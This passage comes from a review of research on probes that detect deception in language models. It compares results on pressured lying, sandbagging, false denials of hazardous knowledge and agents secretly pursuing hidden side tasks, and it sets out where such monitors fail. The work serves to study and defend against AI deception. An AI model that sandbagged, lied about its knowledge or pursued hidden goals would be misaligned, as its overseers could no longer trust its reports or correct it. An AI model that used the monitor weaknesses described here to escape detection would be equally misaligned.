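The gain also varied widely between datasets. The largest was on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise say. There, the probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697, which accounts for 30 per cent of the average gain. An AUC of 0.374 means that honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the default probe would have given 0.626, so much of the improvement on this dataset comes from correcting the reversal. For sandbagging, the probes about concealment did best, raising the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657.

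The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. This shows that some probes suit particular datasets, but finding them still takes labelled examples.

### When the kind is known in advance

For a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. They prompted the model to engage or not engage in that kind, using different wording from the training prompts, and matched probes to datasets by the name of the deception alone. The matching probe ranked among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, whereas a random ranking of the 16 probes would be expected to put it there in 3. It beat the default probe in 12 cases.

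This is decent evidence that a user who knows the kind of deception can often choose a better probe. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that users could achieve the full gain of 0.108 this way. The new datasets again contrast two instructions, which is what the probes learned to distinguish, whereas many of the ten original datasets involve an incentive or a role. The matching probes had AUCs of about 0.99 for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many other probes also did well. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that part of what the probes detect may be common to all kinds of deception.

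### Told to lie but telling the truth

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests more directly what such probes detect, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to give a false answer. The models wrote their own answers this time, and the probes used the activations at the last token. All the probes had an AUC of at least 0.998.

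However, the models often failed to lie. Depending on the model, 29 to 41 per cent of the answers in the deceptive set still contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these answers and tested two of the models' probes on them separately:

| Model | AUC, instruction to lie and false answer | AUC, instruction to lie but correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

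A probe that responded only to false statements would have an AUC of about 0.5 in the last column, because both sets contain correct answers. The near-perfect scores show that these probes detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied.

Kumar checked the answers by searching for the expected words, which is error-prone. For example, one answer he prints correctly places the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" but counts as false because the expected answer was "WWII". Such mistakes can hardly explain the result. An AUC of 0.999 allows very few exceptions, so nearly all the apparently correct answers would have to be deceptive.

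*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar control, in which the probes could still distinguish the instructions when the inserted replies made no claims that could be true or false.

Neither result rules out that the probes detect an intention to lie, since a model might prepare to lie and then give the right answer anyway. Kumar considers it more likely that they detect the instruction, and notes that a decisive test would need models that deceive without being told to. Such a probe may help someone find out whether a model has been instructed to deceive, but it can't show whether a particular answer is true.

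### What varied training texts improve

Kumar also found that probes trained on plainly written answers became less reliable when the style of the answers changed. He therefore trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on answers in four additional styles and tested them on four others. The average AUC on the test styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model.

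For the larger model, Kumar describes this as a recovery from an AUC of 0.485, but that figure comes from another layer. At the layer he used for the new probe, the old training method already gave 0.921. Most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer, and varied training added about 0.06. That is still useful, since it closes more than three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC. But the new examples also differ in whether the prompt contains an instruction to lie, so they may only have made the probe better at recognizing that instruction.

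Training texts can also differ in ways that bear more directly on what deception means. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight linear probes that differ mainly in their training data, using three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model is told to solve a sum and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in the wrong kind of brackets and the incorrect answer is in square brackets, so a probe that responds to disobedience will mistake the truth for a lie. In another, the false answer is more likely than the true one, and in the third, the model plays someone with a false belief.

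All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Adding these answers is the textual equivalent of adding red circles and green triangles to the images, and it requires someone to identify the misleading property first.

### Matching the probe to a threat

Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to begin with a threat model, a description of the harm they want to prevent and how it might come about. They recommend then writing prompts that express the kind of deception involved, testing the probe on matching scenarios and considering a combination of several probes. This advice applies the argument for letting users define "house" to a practical problem. A bank worried about invented sources and a laboratory worried about hidden abilities want to detect different things, and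 there is no reason to expect the same examples to work for both.

The advice works best for people who already know a good deal about what they fear. Suppose a specialized probe has an AUC of 0.80 for the right kind of deception and 0.60 for any other, while a general probe has 0.72 for all of them. If p is the probability that the user has guessed the right kind, the specialized probe is better on average only if

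0.80p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.72

which means that p must exceed 0.6. A company that has seen the same problem several times may be that confident. One that wants to catch deception it hasn't thought of can't be.

Combining probes trained on different kinds of deception reduces the need to guess which kind will occur, but it produces more false alarms. If each of 16 probes flags 1 per cent of honest answers and their mistakes are independent, at least one probe will flag about 15 per cent of honest answers (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Correlated probes would flag fewer honest answers, but each would also catch less deception that the others miss.

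Users also need to know what a probe might flag besides the deception they are worried about. Al Zami and colleagues studied models that claim not to know the answer to a hazardous question although they do. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who hide their knowledge and characters who are honest, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting vector mostly responded to how denials sound, whether or not they were true. At its usual threshold, it flagged 88 per cent of the false denials and 95 per cent of the honest ones.

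They then held the wording constant by inserting the same denials after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. The new vector distinguished lies from identically worded honest answers with an AUC of 0.79. Three vectors based on characters had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions. The new method also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies to test.

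To match the probe to the threat, the researchers had to notice that wording was the problem and verify what the model knew, because writing "conceal what you know" in a prompt was not enough. A user would also need labelled examples to set a threshold, and examples of successful deception are hard to collect. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, and none caught more than 47 per cent of the lies.

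### The case for a shared component

If the activations for different kinds of deception have something in common, a user may not need to choose which kind to probe for. Kumar rejects the idea of a single direction, partly because the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, gives an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But this doesn't test whether one direction is enough, because the activations may vary most with the topic of the question, and the full linear probe, which reaches 0.998 or more, also uses a single direction.

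His stronger evidence is that probes often fail on other datasets. In the 27B model, the probe trained on instructions to lie had an AUC of 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's belief. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that even such failures don't rule out a shared direction.

A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with a variance of 1, and honest answers average (0, 0). Lies of kind A average (2, 3) and lies of kind B average (2, −3), so both raise the first activation. The AUCs are:

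| Training data | AUC on kind A | AUC on kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Kind B | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Each specialized probe scores the other kind of lie lower than honest answers. Training a probe on both kinds cancels out the second activation and leaves the shared direction (1, 0). A user who knows which kind of lie to look for still does better with the probe specialized for it, so matching the probe to the kind of lie is useful even when the two kinds share a direction.

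Ying and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic or fiction, worked well on the other four but largely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well as the best specialized probe for each. The researchers also removed directions from the activations one after another and found that some carried information about every kind of truth, while others worked for only one.

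Ordinary cosine similarity predicted poorly whether a probe for one kind would work on another. It accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in AUC, compared with 98 per cent for a version that uses the covariance Σ of the test data:

uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

This version gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

The shared direction was less useful for changing the model's behaviour. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specialized directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the shared direction made them slightly less likely. A monitor can use a direction that the model doesn't rely on, but such a direction doesn't explain how the model decides to lie.

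Other results suggest that the shared component is real but hard to isolate. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and restricted it to a few principal components. With 14 or 15 suitable components, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for reports about insider trading and from 0.61 to 0.83 for sandbagging. Finding those components required labelled examples of the kind of deception being tested. When a language model picked components from descriptions alone, it achieved 78 per cent of the gain for insider trading but only 25 per cent of the gain for sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) also found that directions for truth depend heavily on the layer, the type of task and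 the instructions.

The best evidence for a general detector comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of examples. They tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some of the agents were also instructed to pursue a hidden task, and the strongest probe identified the steps towards it with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and a probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995.

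This is impressive, especially as most of the training conversations were simple and artificial. But the strongest probe is a small transformer that combines many layers and tokens, so its success doesn't show that there is a single direction. The probe detects falsehoods in general, so whoever uses it still has to define what to look for through a question. To monitor an agent, the researchers ask one after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for, and compare the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". For long tasks, that question caused false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

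Even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would leave the user to decide whether role-play counts as deception. Natarajan and colleagues treat it as a mistake when a probe flags harmless fiction or role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts the beliefs of the model's default assistant character, so the probe should flag a model that denies the Moon landing while playing a conspiracy theorist. They argue that readers see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. A company that publishes interactive novels would probably prefer the first rule, and one that answers medical questions the second. Both could use the same detector but would have to act on its results differently.
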